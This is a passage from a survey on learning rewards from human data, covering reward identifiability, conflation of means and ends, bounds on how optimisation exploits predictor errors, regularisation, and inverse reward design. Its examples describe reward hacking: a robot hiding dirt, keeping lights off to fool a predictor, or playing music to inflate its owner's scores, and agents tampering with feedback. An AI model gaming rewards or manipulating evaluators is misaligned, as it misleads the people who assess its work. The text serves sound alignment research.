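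The penalty for entering and the reward for leaving no longer cancel out for someone less patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reward of 10 for leaving is worth only 5 at the time of entering, so a visit to the kitchen carries a net penalty of at least 4. A person with the altered reward function would therefore avoid the kitchen more than a person with the original.

Theorem 2 generalises this. If two people share a reward function but have different discount factors, or live in environments where actions have different effects, their policies together identify the reward up to an added constant, provided the differences are large and varied enough. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. If the discount factors or environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

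The learner may also be able to identify the reward from how behaviour changes as a deadline approaches, if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows the value of the final state. But Cao and colleagues note that it still can't identify the reward of a state the person can't reach, since she never acts there. If the owner can't get into her attic, watching her walk around the house won't show what she thinks of the attic.

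Actions with uncertain results create another ambiguity. Suppose vacuuming beside a shelf knocks over a vase one time in ten. One possible reward function gives 1 if the vase survives and −9 if it falls, and another gives 0 in both cases. Both give vacuuming there an average reward of 0, so the owner's decision whether to do it doesn't distinguish them. In a house with a wobblier shelf, where the vase falls half the time, the first reward function gives vacuuming an average of −4 and the second still gives it 0.

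*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of change in general. Such a change can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same, and it can give any reward to an outcome that is impossible in the current environment. Data that depends only on the averages is therefore consistent with any reward for a disaster that can't yet happen. In the vase example, watching the owner in both houses would help, and so would asking her to score the fall by itself.

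Skalse and colleagues point out that a learner often doesn't need to identify the reward uniquely. Let $f(R)$ be the data that reward function $R$ would produce, given unlimited amounts of it, and let $g(R)$ be the result the designers want, such as the best policy. The data is sufficient if

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \implies g(R') = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward function and $R'$ is any other candidate. Whether the data is good enough therefore depends on its use. The two reward functions for vacuuming agree about every decision in the old house, so a robot that stays there can use either one. If it moves, it may need to know which is correct.

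### Means mistaken for ends

A learner can also make mistakes when it ignores the difference between present and future reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case an assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

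They show how much damage this mistake can do in an environment with three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal and a large number $M$ in the terminal goal. In either of the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The agent can move straight from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state.

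Suppose the terminal goal is a dinner party worth 100, the instrumental goal is peeling potatoes, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The best policy always tries to move on, and its average reward per step is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.01 \times 99}{1.02} \approx 0.97.$$

Suppose the robot has seen its owner choose to peel potatoes, and it gives peeling a reward of 2 instead of −1. An error of 3 is small compared with the reward of 100 for the party. But by the robot's estimates, peeling forever earns 2 per step, while always moving on earns only 1 because parties are so rare. The robot therefore keeps peeling, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest that any policy can get.

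Theorem 1 makes this precise. The value of a state, $V_*$, measures the future reward that a person acting optimally can expect from it, relative to the long-run average. A learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, after a change of units, it equals

$$(1-\beta)r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. However small the minimum degree of conflation $\beta$ is, there are environments of this form, with a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$, in which maximising $\hat r$ gives a true average reward of −1.

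A standard method of learning from comparisons can produce this conflation. The method assumes that people choose between two short stretches of behaviour according to the rewards in them, but a person may also consider what is likely to happen next. If both stretches start in the same state and last one step, her choice then depends on the values of the states they end in, and the method treats the difference in value as a difference in reward. Theorem 2 shows that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the method learns the value function plus a constant. In the three-state environment, the result is an average reward of −1 for any $M$ above about 1.01 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

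This is consistent with the kitchen example, where adding a made-up value function to the reward changed nothing because the bonus for being in the kitchen came with an equal penalty for entering it. The robot in the potato example gets the bonus without the penalty, so it can collect the bonus again and again.

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for their three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't visit highly rewarding states often, and it can keep returning to states that are useful but unrewarding in themselves. They see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with a learned reward function, where an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to fetch the key.

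Hypothetical questions could help to separate means from ends. Alice might say that she would choose ice cream over vegetables if both were equally healthy, which would give the assistant good evidence that she eats vegetables for her health. A learner could also use a model of choice that includes people's expectations about the future. Marklund and colleagues warn, however, that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

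### Preferences and irrationality

All these ways of identifying the reward assume that the learner knows how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

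For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. An owner who keeps her house spotless may love cleanliness and pursue it sensibly. She may instead hate cleanliness and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and clean out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every house, so observing her in more environments doesn't help distinguish them.

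When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function turns a program for a sensible person into one for her perverse counterpart, and this takes very little extra code. The explanation from pure habit may be even simpler than the sensible one, because it only has to describe what she does, while the sensible one has to specify both her preferences and her biases.

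The argument is only partly formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. But being able to invent a language that favours the correct explanation doesn't help a designer much, because choosing it would require already knowing something about that explanation.

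They conclude that learners need "normative assumptions" about people's preferences or planning, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For example, designers could assume that the owner's choices are sensible when the options are simple and she has time to think.

Verbal data doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behavior. When the owner says that a broken vase would be dreadful, the robot has to assume that she means what she says in order to infer that vases matter. If she always said the opposite of what she thought, the same sentence would be evidence that she wanted the vase broken.

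### Learning what is good or what an evaluator would report

A related disagreement is about what a predictor learns from an evaluator's reports. The owner's scores could measure how clean the house is or how clean she would say it is. These two hypotheses agree whenever she is right, but differ about a floor with dirt hidden under the rug. In the weighted-sum model, "clean" and "looks clean to the owner" are two features that always have the same value in the data, so the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them.

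A reward signal alone can't show which hypothesis is right, but decoupled data can describe the cases where the hypotheses differ. The owner can say in advance that a floor with dirt under the rug deserves a 0, even if she wouldn't notice the dirt at the time. That score rules out the hypothesis that reward depends on how the floor looks to her.

A sceptic can reply that the data also fit another hypothesis, that reward is whatever the owner says when someone describes the situation to her in full. This hypothesis also predicts a 0 for the hidden dirt. More generally, the hypothesis that a situation's reward is whatever score the data will give it fits any possible data. Designers can rule it out only by building in the assumption that scores are evidence about something else, as Everitt and Hutter do with their integrated Bayesian predictor.

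Mistakes in the data strengthen the sceptic's case. Suppose the owner gives 1,000 verdicts of "good" or "bad" and ten of them are wrong. If the predictor expects 1 percent of verdicts to be random mistakes, the hypothesis that she reports what is good gives her verdicts a probability of about $2^{-81}$. A hypothesis that correctly predicts what she says, mistakes included, gives them a probability of 1. The first hypothesis remains more probable only if its prior probability is more than $2^{81}$ times higher. That is possible, since describing exactly when a person goes wrong can take far more than 81 bits. But if all ten mistakes have one simple cause, such as her liking for the smell of bleach, a predictor could easily learn to reproduce them.

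A more optimistic view is that learned concepts generalise well in practice. A post from the AI safety company Conjecture argues that deep learning is good at learning concepts with fuzzy boundaries, and that GPT-3 already seemed to have a fair grasp of common-sense morality. It adds that people could correct a learned utility function after deployment by supplying the right data. An agent that keeps learning would also get feedback when it acted on a mistaken idea of what is good.

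That feedback can't undo an irreversible action, and the agent never receives it if the mistake leads the agent to avoid the situations where it would learn better. The feedback also comes from the same evaluator. If the owner never lifts the rug, the robot can sweep dirt under it for years, and each good score will confirm the wrong hypothesis.

### Values under new concepts

So far the predictor's features have stayed the same, but an agent that learns more about the world may describe it differently. Suppose a robot has a single feature for "clean" and accurate scores for clean and dirty rooms. It then learns about bacteria and replaces this feature with two, "free of visible dirt" and "free of germs". In every room the owner has scored, both were true or both were false. If an ultraviolet lamp kills the germs in a dusty room, the data doesn't determine that room's reward, although the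 same data was enough when the robot had only the "clean" feature.

Conjecture argues that a utility function fixed in advance can't survive such changes. If its input is the agent's internal description of the world, a radical change in that description will leave the function "mangled". To prevent this, designers would have to know a future superintelligence's concepts in advance. Conjecture therefore expects agents to learn their utility functions. It argues that if the learned functions use the same kind of neural network as the rest of the agent, they should generalise about as far as the agent's capabilities do.

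The comparison with capabilities has a weakness, because the robot can correct a wrong new theory of bacteria when its predictions fail, but if it decides that only germs matter, no experiment on the room will contradict it. A more radical case involves two people, one who cares about happy human beings and another who cares about happy minds of any kind, including simulated ones. They might make the same choices throughout an ordinary life, so a record of those choices wouldn't show which of the two a predictor was learning from.

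People disagree about whether such questions already have answers. On one view they do, because the owner's reasons for wanting a clean house can extend to cases she never considered. If she cleans to keep her child healthy, the dusty room without germs is fine. More data about her reasons would then identify its reward, even though her scores for rooms didn't. Everitt and Hutter's formalism makes this kind of assumption, because their true utility function gives a value to every possible sequence of states, including those no one has imagined.

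On the opposing view, her values may not extend that far. She never distinguished dust from germs, and her reasons may conflict, since health favours the lamp and pride in the house favours the duster. She can still answer if the robot asks her, but she may be making up her mind on the spot. If mentioning her guests before her child would have changed her answer, then the robot's wording determined which value it learned. Armstrong and colleagues would call this process riggable.

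Asking the same question in several ways would give some evidence about which view is right in a particular case. If the owner gives the same answer whether the robot starts with health, guests or housework, the predictor has a stable answer to learn. If her answer depends on where the robot starts, more data of the same kind won't identify a single reward, and someone has to decide which of her answers should count.

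## How far can an agent's behaviour depart from the training data before the predictor misleads it?

A reward predictor can be accurate on average and still be dangerous to follow. Even when the data is sufficient to determine every reward, a trained predictor will usually get some situations slightly wrong and a few badly wrong. An agent that seeks high predicted rewards tends to end up in situations where the predictor overestimates the reward.

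### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose that before the robot arrives, the owner scores 1,000 photographs of her living room, each showing it in a different state, and the predictor trains on all of them equally. It estimates 999 of the rewards correctly. The remaining photograph shows the room filthy and with the lights off. Its true reward is 0, but the predictor detects no dirt in the dark and estimates 1. Because the room needs repainting, the highest true reward of any state is 0.5, for the tidiest one.

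The mean squared error is only $\frac{1}{1000}(1-0)^2 = 0.001$, and a designer who checks 100 of the photographs at random has a 90 percent chance of finding no mistake. But a robot that can choose the state will find the mistake, just as it would find the one faulty sensor in a thousand rooms. It will turn off the lights and let the dirt pile up, because an estimate of 1 is higher than an estimate of 0.5. It then loses 0.5 per step for as long as it runs.

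Greater ability makes this worse. If a clumsy robot could reach only 100 of the states, picked at random, there would be a 10 percent chance that the dark room was among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the underlying problem a "reward-model generalization gap", meaning that a predictor's quality differs between the behaviour that produced its data and the behaviour of a policy optimised against it. With harder optimisation, the policy may more often visit situations that are rare in the data.

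### A bound on the damage

How much damage the errors can do depends on how much more often the agent visits a situation than the data describes it. Let $D(s)$ be the share of the data that describes situation $s$, let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there, and let $\Delta(s) = |RP(s) - \dot R(s)|$ be the size of the predictor's error. The mean squared error on the data is

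$$e = \sum_s D(s)\,\Delta(s)^2.$$

Now suppose the policy visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the data does, so that $d_\pi(s) \le C\,D(s)$ for every $s$. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, which gives

$$\Big(\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\Delta(s)\Big)^2 \le \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\Delta(s)^2 \le C\sum_s D(s)\,\Delta(s)^2 = Ce.$$

The predictor's mean absolute error in the situations the policy visits is therefore at most $\sqrt{Ce}$.

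If the same $C$ also covers the best policy, regret is limited. The predictor can underestimate the best policy's reward per step by at most $\sqrt{Ce}$ and overestimate the agent's by at most the same amount. The agent picked its policy because the predicted reward was at least as high as the best policy's, so the true reward can be lower by at most $2\sqrt{Ce}$ per step.

For $e = 0.0001$, the limits are:

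| $C$ | Mean absolute error at most | Regret per step at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret is at most 1 per step even without the theorem. The theorem's limit on regret therefore adds no information once $C$ reaches 2,500, and its limit on the error adds none once $C$ reaches 10,000.

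In the living room, a robot that always keeps the lights off spends all its time in a state that makes up a thousandth of the data, so $C$ is 1,000. The bound gives $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.001} = 1$, which is exactly the predictor's error in the dark room.

The condition on the best policy matters because staying close to the data prevents large overestimates but not underestimates. The agent may miss an excellent situation that the predictor undervalues because the data contains few examples of it. If the agent is restricted to policies within the limit $C$, the bound still holds, but it compares the agent only with the best of those policies.

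*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding measure for language models, with the model's own answers as the data. It replaces the largest ratio between policy and data with the average ratio over what the policy does. Suppose a policy behaves like the data except that it spends 1 percent of its time in a situation that makes up 0.01 percent of the data. The largest ratio is 100, but the average is about 2. With $e = 0.0001$, using the average lowers the limit on the mean error from 0.1 to 0.014.

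No method of choosing answers can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for any such method, and any average ratio $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error $e$ for which the regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{Ce}$. At $C = 2{,}500$ and $e = 0.0001$, this lower bound is 0.125.

### Which data is safe to optimise against

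Spreading the data evenly over all situations guarantees low regret only if the predictor's error shrinks as the number of situations grows. If there are $n$ situations and the agent can settle in any one of them, $C$ equals $n$. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 per step, the mean squared error must then be at most $0.0025/n$. That is 0.0000025 for the living room, and about 0.0000000024 for a house with 20 rooms that can each be clean or dirty.

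Leaving situations out of the training data is worse. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) work out the lowest true reward consistent with an estimate known to be good in the situations a reference policy visits. In situations that policy never visits, nothing constrains the true reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

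The amount of search matters as well as the data. In Best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The chance that a particular answer is picked is at most $N$ times the chance that the language model writes it in a single attempt, so $C$ is at most $N$. Generating more answers makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but it also raises the limit on the error, which is $\sqrt{Ne}$.

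Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues bound the total loss by $C/N + \sqrt{Ne}$, where $N$ is the number of drafts and $C$ now measures how well the model's drafts cover the good answers. With $C = 10$ and $e = 0.0001$, this expression equals 0.2 for 100 drafts and about 1 for 10,000. They also prove that the actual loss grows with $N$ in some cases. When they ran the method on a set of maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of drafts increased.

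### Keeping the agent near the data

Regularisation limits this search by subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward when the agent departs from a base policy, usually the one that produced the data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove what such a penalty can achieve, assuming that the estimated and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount.

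In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise it block the entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Let $\chi^2$ be the average ratio between how often the new policy and the base policy visit a situation and take an action there, minus 1. With every reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Theorem 5.1 states that

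$$\text{true improvement} \ge \frac1r\Big(\text{estimated improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the estimated improvement is 1. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25, the true improvement is at least 0.41. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the lower bound falls to −0.43, so the new policy could be worse than the one it replaced. Liu and colleagues derive a sharper bound by solving for the worst true reward exactly. It gives 0.50 and −0.40 in the same two cases, so it still doesn't guarantee an improvement when the new policy has moved too far from the base policy.

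Developers of language models usually penalise a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio and so penalises rare events much less. Suppose a policy spends a tenth of its time in a situation that the base policy visits once in a million steps, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its KL divergence is only about 1.1, while $\chi^2$ is about 10,000. If the predictor were completely wrong about that situation, its mean squared error would rise by only one millionth. Huang and colleagues report that on some problems a KL penalty fails at any strength, whereas a suitable $\chi^2$ penalty always brings regret down to the order of $\sqrt{Ce}$.

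It also matters whether the penalty applies to the agent's choices or to the states they lead to. Suppose the base robot has a 0.1 percent chance per step of going down the cellar stairs, from which it can't return, and the new robot has a 1 percent chance. The two behave almost identically at any single step, but after 100 steps the base robot has a 10 percent chance of being in the cellar and the new one has a 63 percent chance.

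Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are the same when a task consists of a single answer, but they differ when an agent acts over many steps. The table shows the true rewards in three of their simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic restrictions | Insulin dosing |
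|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

These are medians over five runs at the penalty strength that worked best for each method. Designers who can't observe the true reward would have trouble finding that strength. In the pandemic results, the penalised agent avoided disaster but gained only a small part of what it would have gained from training on the true reward.

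### Fixed data and fresh data

Designers can try to keep the training data matched to the agent's behaviour instead of restricting that behaviour. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that collecting more of the same kind of data may not help. If the predictor is too simple to represent the true reward exactly, training finds the best approximation for the situations in the data, which may be a poor one for the situations the agent visits later.

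Suppose the true reward of a day is 0.2 with no vacuuming, 0.5 with one hour and 0.3 with two hours, because the noise becomes tiresome. Days with no vacuuming and days with one hour each make up 49.5 percent of the data, and two-hour days make up 1 percent. A predictor that can only fit a straight line gives estimates of about 0.21, 0.48 and 0.75. The robot therefore vacuums for two hours a day, and a million more scores in the same proportions would not change the line.

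Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old data to match the new behaviour. If the robot now divides its days equally between one and two hours of vacuuming, each score for a two-hour day counts 50 times and the scores for days without vacuuming don't count. The new line correctly gives 0.5 for one hour and 0.3 for two. But it also gives 0.7 for no vacuuming, so a robot free to choose would stop vacuuming. They acknowledge that their correction doesn't guarantee the best policy, although it beat the standard methods in their experiments on summaries and chatbot answers.

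Reweighting also depends on overlap between the training data and the agent's behaviour. The upper bound on the predictor's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and when the data consists of comparisons, each weight is the product of two ratios, one for each answer. If both answers have become ten times as likely, their comparison counts 100 times as much, even if it is mistaken.

The other option is to collect new judgments as the agent changes. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argued that policies from the middle of training should produce data that covers the target better than the original set does. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) used coverage to compare two ways of training on people's preferences. It found that methods that train directly on a fixed set of comparisons need the data to cover everything, while reinforcement learning on a reward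 model can work with partial coverage, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). "Online" here means that the agent keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score, which doesn't require new human judgments.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse what new judgments add. They study direct preference optimisation, a method in which a language model learns from comparisons without a separate reward predictor. The model starts from a base policy, and the aim is to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy's parameters. Leaving out constants, a learner restricted to comparisons of the base policy's answers needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ of them in the worst case. A learner that collects a fresh batch from its current policy in each round needs only about

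$$\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $R$ limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting point. With $C$ at a million, $R$ at 14 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, that is about 7 million comparisons instead of 10 billion.

Fresh data has this advantage because each round improves the next. The first batch moves the policy a little closer to the ideal one, so the new policy produces relevant answers more often, and comparisons of those answers are more informative. The first batch still needs about $C$ comparisons because the learner starts with only the base policy. The result also assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the feedback is exact. Otherwise, as Kim and colleagues point out, the learned preferences converge to those of whoever gives the feedback.

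Fixed data can be enough if the agent never leaves the region the data came from. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a learner that only chooses among answers drawn from the base policy, each either good or bad. If at least one answer in ten is good, a set of 46 will include a good one at least 99 percent of the time. The learner has to find a good answer in the set, and it trains on sets of answers from the same policy with the good ones marked.

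Whether it can learn to do this from a finite number of examples depends on which reward functions the designers consider possible. Hanneke and colleagues consider lists of answer pairs in which one answer is marked good and the other bad. The "alignment dimension" is the length of the longest list for which every possible marking agrees with some candidate reward function, and learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. If every candidate calls a plan good when its noise is below some threshold, the dimension is 0, because no candidate prefers the louder plan in any pair. If there are infinitely many situations and any assignment of rewards is possible, the dimension is infinite, and a fixed dataset is not enough even without any departure from the base policy.

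### Independence against coverage

Data from the agent's own behaviour covers the states the agent visits, but the agent can influence it more easily than data that arrives independently, which may not cover those states.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that agents learn to exploit a reward model that is no longer being trained. They recommend feedback during training so that the user can correct the loopholes an agent finds, but they also list this feedback among the things an agent might tamper with. Feedback on the agent's behaviour also comes too late to prevent an accident.

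Even with full coverage, the predictor can mislead the agent if the agent influences the scores. Suppose the robot learns that its owner gives higher scores if it plays her favourite song while she inspects a room. She then gives 0.9 to rooms with a true reward of 0.2. The data covers exactly the situations the robot visits, so $C$ is 1, and the predictor reproduces her scores perfectly, but its error relative to the true reward is 0.7. The $e$ in the bound measures distance from the true reward, so testing the predictor against more of her scores would wrongly estimate $e$ as zero.

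Questions about hypothetical situations can ease the conflict, because they let the data describe situations the agent hasn't visited. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data describes situations in the proportions in which a planned policy would visit them, then $C$ for that policy is at most $1/\alpha$. Suppose the robot plans to spend all its time in a situation that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. If the designers devote a tenth of the questions to that situation, $C$ falls from 10,000 to about 10 without the robot having to carry out the plan. With $e$ still at 0.0001, the limit on the mean error falls from 1 to 0.032.

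The answers may change the robot's plan, however, and the new plan may lead somewhere else that the data hardly covers, so the designers have to ask again. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent with an explicit model of its environment could use it to ask about outcomes that haven't happened yet. The agent could then ask about each new plan as it forms, but it would also influence what is asked. To limit that influence, the designers could have a separate program, which isn't rewarded for favourable answers, describe each plan in a standard form. The robot could still learn to favour plans that sound better than they are.

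If the designers know which features matter, they can choose many of the questions before the agent has any plans. Kim and colleagues construct a fixed set of questions that varies all the features enough to keep the predictor's uncertainty low everywhere. In the earlier example of a reward with three weights, such a set would include a day with a broken vase, whether or not any robot was likely to break one. In each of two rounds, half of the data comes from this set and half from the current policy, so only a quarter of all the data comes from a policy shaped by earlier feedback. The number of comparisons required then no longer depends on $C$. The method still requires exact feedback, and it can't vary a feature that the designers left out.

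All of this assumes the owner can judge a described situation about as well as a real one. If she overrates the planned situation by 0.3 whenever she hears it described, and these descriptions make up a tenth of the data, her answers to them add 0.009 to $e$. The limit on the mean error is then at least $\sqrt{10 \times 0.009} = 0.3$, the size of her mistake. Leike and colleagues warn that generated videos of unfamiliar situations may omit important details or make no sense to people. They think descriptions in ordinary language may work better, though these leave out details too. The owner can easily say that a filthy room is just as bad with the lights off, but this corrects the estimate for the dark photograph only if the predictor links her sentence to that photograph.

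## What can an agent do when its reward predictor may be wrong?

When the robot can't tell from the data what the attic's reward is, it still has to decide whether to go there. It can plan for several possible rewards, search less hard for the plan with the highest estimated reward, or leave the decision to a person. None of these methods reveals the true reward, but each can limit the harm an agent does while the reward is unknown.

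### A reward function as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Because the function has no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally will drive into any lava in its way.

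"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat the designer's reward function as evidence about what she wants in the places she had in mind. If she had only dirt and grass in mind, a penalty for lava wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour there, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that lava is harmless. Her function is a form of decoupled data because it informs the robot about terrain it hasn't reached yet, and inverse reward design is a way to work out which terrain that data covers.

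The true reward is again a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights $w$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde M$ the environment she wrote them for. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average total of each feature that the robot would collect in $\tilde M$ by following $\tilde w$. The method assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour she values. By Bayes' rule,

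$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the functions she could have written.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and she has only two functions to choose from. One sends the robot along a dirt path worth 0, and the other sends it across ten squares of grass. If she values grass at −0.3 per square, she chooses the dirt function with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95 percent. If she values it at +0.3, the probability is about 5 percent. A robot that starts out considering both values equally likely and receives the dirt function becomes about 95 percent sure that grass is bad. But neither function leads the robot across lava in $\tilde M$, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula. The robot's beliefs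 about lava therefore don't change if they were initially independent of its beliefs about grass.

Calculating $Z(w)$ requires solving a planning problem for every function she could have written. As a shortcut, the robot can work out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ under her function, treat this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

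Being unsure whether terrain is lava won't help a robot that only maximises expected reward. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and every step costs 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses two squares of unfamiliar red terrain, while a detour on dirt takes eight steps. The robot assigns equal probability to each red square being lava (−10), gravel (0) or scattered gold (10).

| Route | If lava | If gravel | If gold | Average | Worst case |
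|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average weight on red terrain is 0, so a robot that plans with averages takes the short route, just like the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the plan whose worst case across that sample is best, which is the detour.

The robot can look for the worst case over a whole plan or separately at each step. Suppose red squares are worth −10 and blue squares 10 under one set of weights, and the reverse under another. A plan that crosses one of each is worth 0 under both sets, but taking the worst value of each square gives −20. The step-by-step method is more cautious, and it worked better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests. They think this is because different sets of weights in the sample can penalise different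 dangerous terrains, while the whole-plan method needs a single set that penalises them all.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. If staying put counts as 0 under every set of weights, the robot moves only when it expects to gain under all of them, so it stays where it is when it knows little about its surroundings. In the tests, the average features in the training environment worked best as the reference point, probably because the test maps looked much like the training map.

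In these simulations, the training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It also had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training. On some new squares, one sensor indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The cautious robot went instead to a target that both sensors indicated.

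In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava fairly well when the designer's function used these measurements directly. It did worse when her function used a classifier that was trained only on dirt, grass and targets and so had to label lava as one of them.

The method depends on the true reward being among the possibilities the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if terrain were encoded as colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't represent what the designer wants. Their model of the designer's mistakes also leaves out systematic bias.

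### Predictors that agree and are wrong

A neural network trained on thousands of scores usually returns one number for each situation, without a list of alternatives. A common substitute for that list is an ensemble, a group of predictors trained on the same data from different random starting points. The agent treats disagreement among the predictors as a sign of uncertainty.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers the usual ways of combining the estimates:

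$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

The average runs over the possible rewards $r$, and $\tau$ sets the degree of caution. If two predictors give the attic 0.9 and 0.1, the result is close to their mean, 0.5, for a very large $\tau$. It is 0.42 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.17 for $\tau = 0.1$, and it approaches the lower estimate, 0.1, as $\tau$ approaches zero. A third common rule, which subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean, approximates the same formula.

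No setting of $\tau$ helps if every predictor makes the same mistake. Suppose three predictors give the dark, filthy living room 0.8, 0.9 and 1, although its true reward is 0. Even the lowest estimate is far too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the error that all judges share, here 0.9, from the differences between them, here 0.1. Averaging cancels the differences but leaves the shared error, which the agent can exploit. Disagreement measures only the differences, so it cannot be used to detect the shared error.

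Predictors often share mistakes because they learn from the same data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models for language models generalised better than single reward models. Ensembles did best when their members also differed in pretraining, the earlier, more general stage of training. But some forms of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but after long training the panel's reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on maths problems fell.

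Other recent methods estimate uncertainty more directly:

- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets an error margin by comparing predictions with judgments held back from training. It then gives less weight to unreliable rewards, and reports less reward hacking than standard training on three datasets.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the model's uncertainty with uncertainty about people's preferences, and reports 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid environments.
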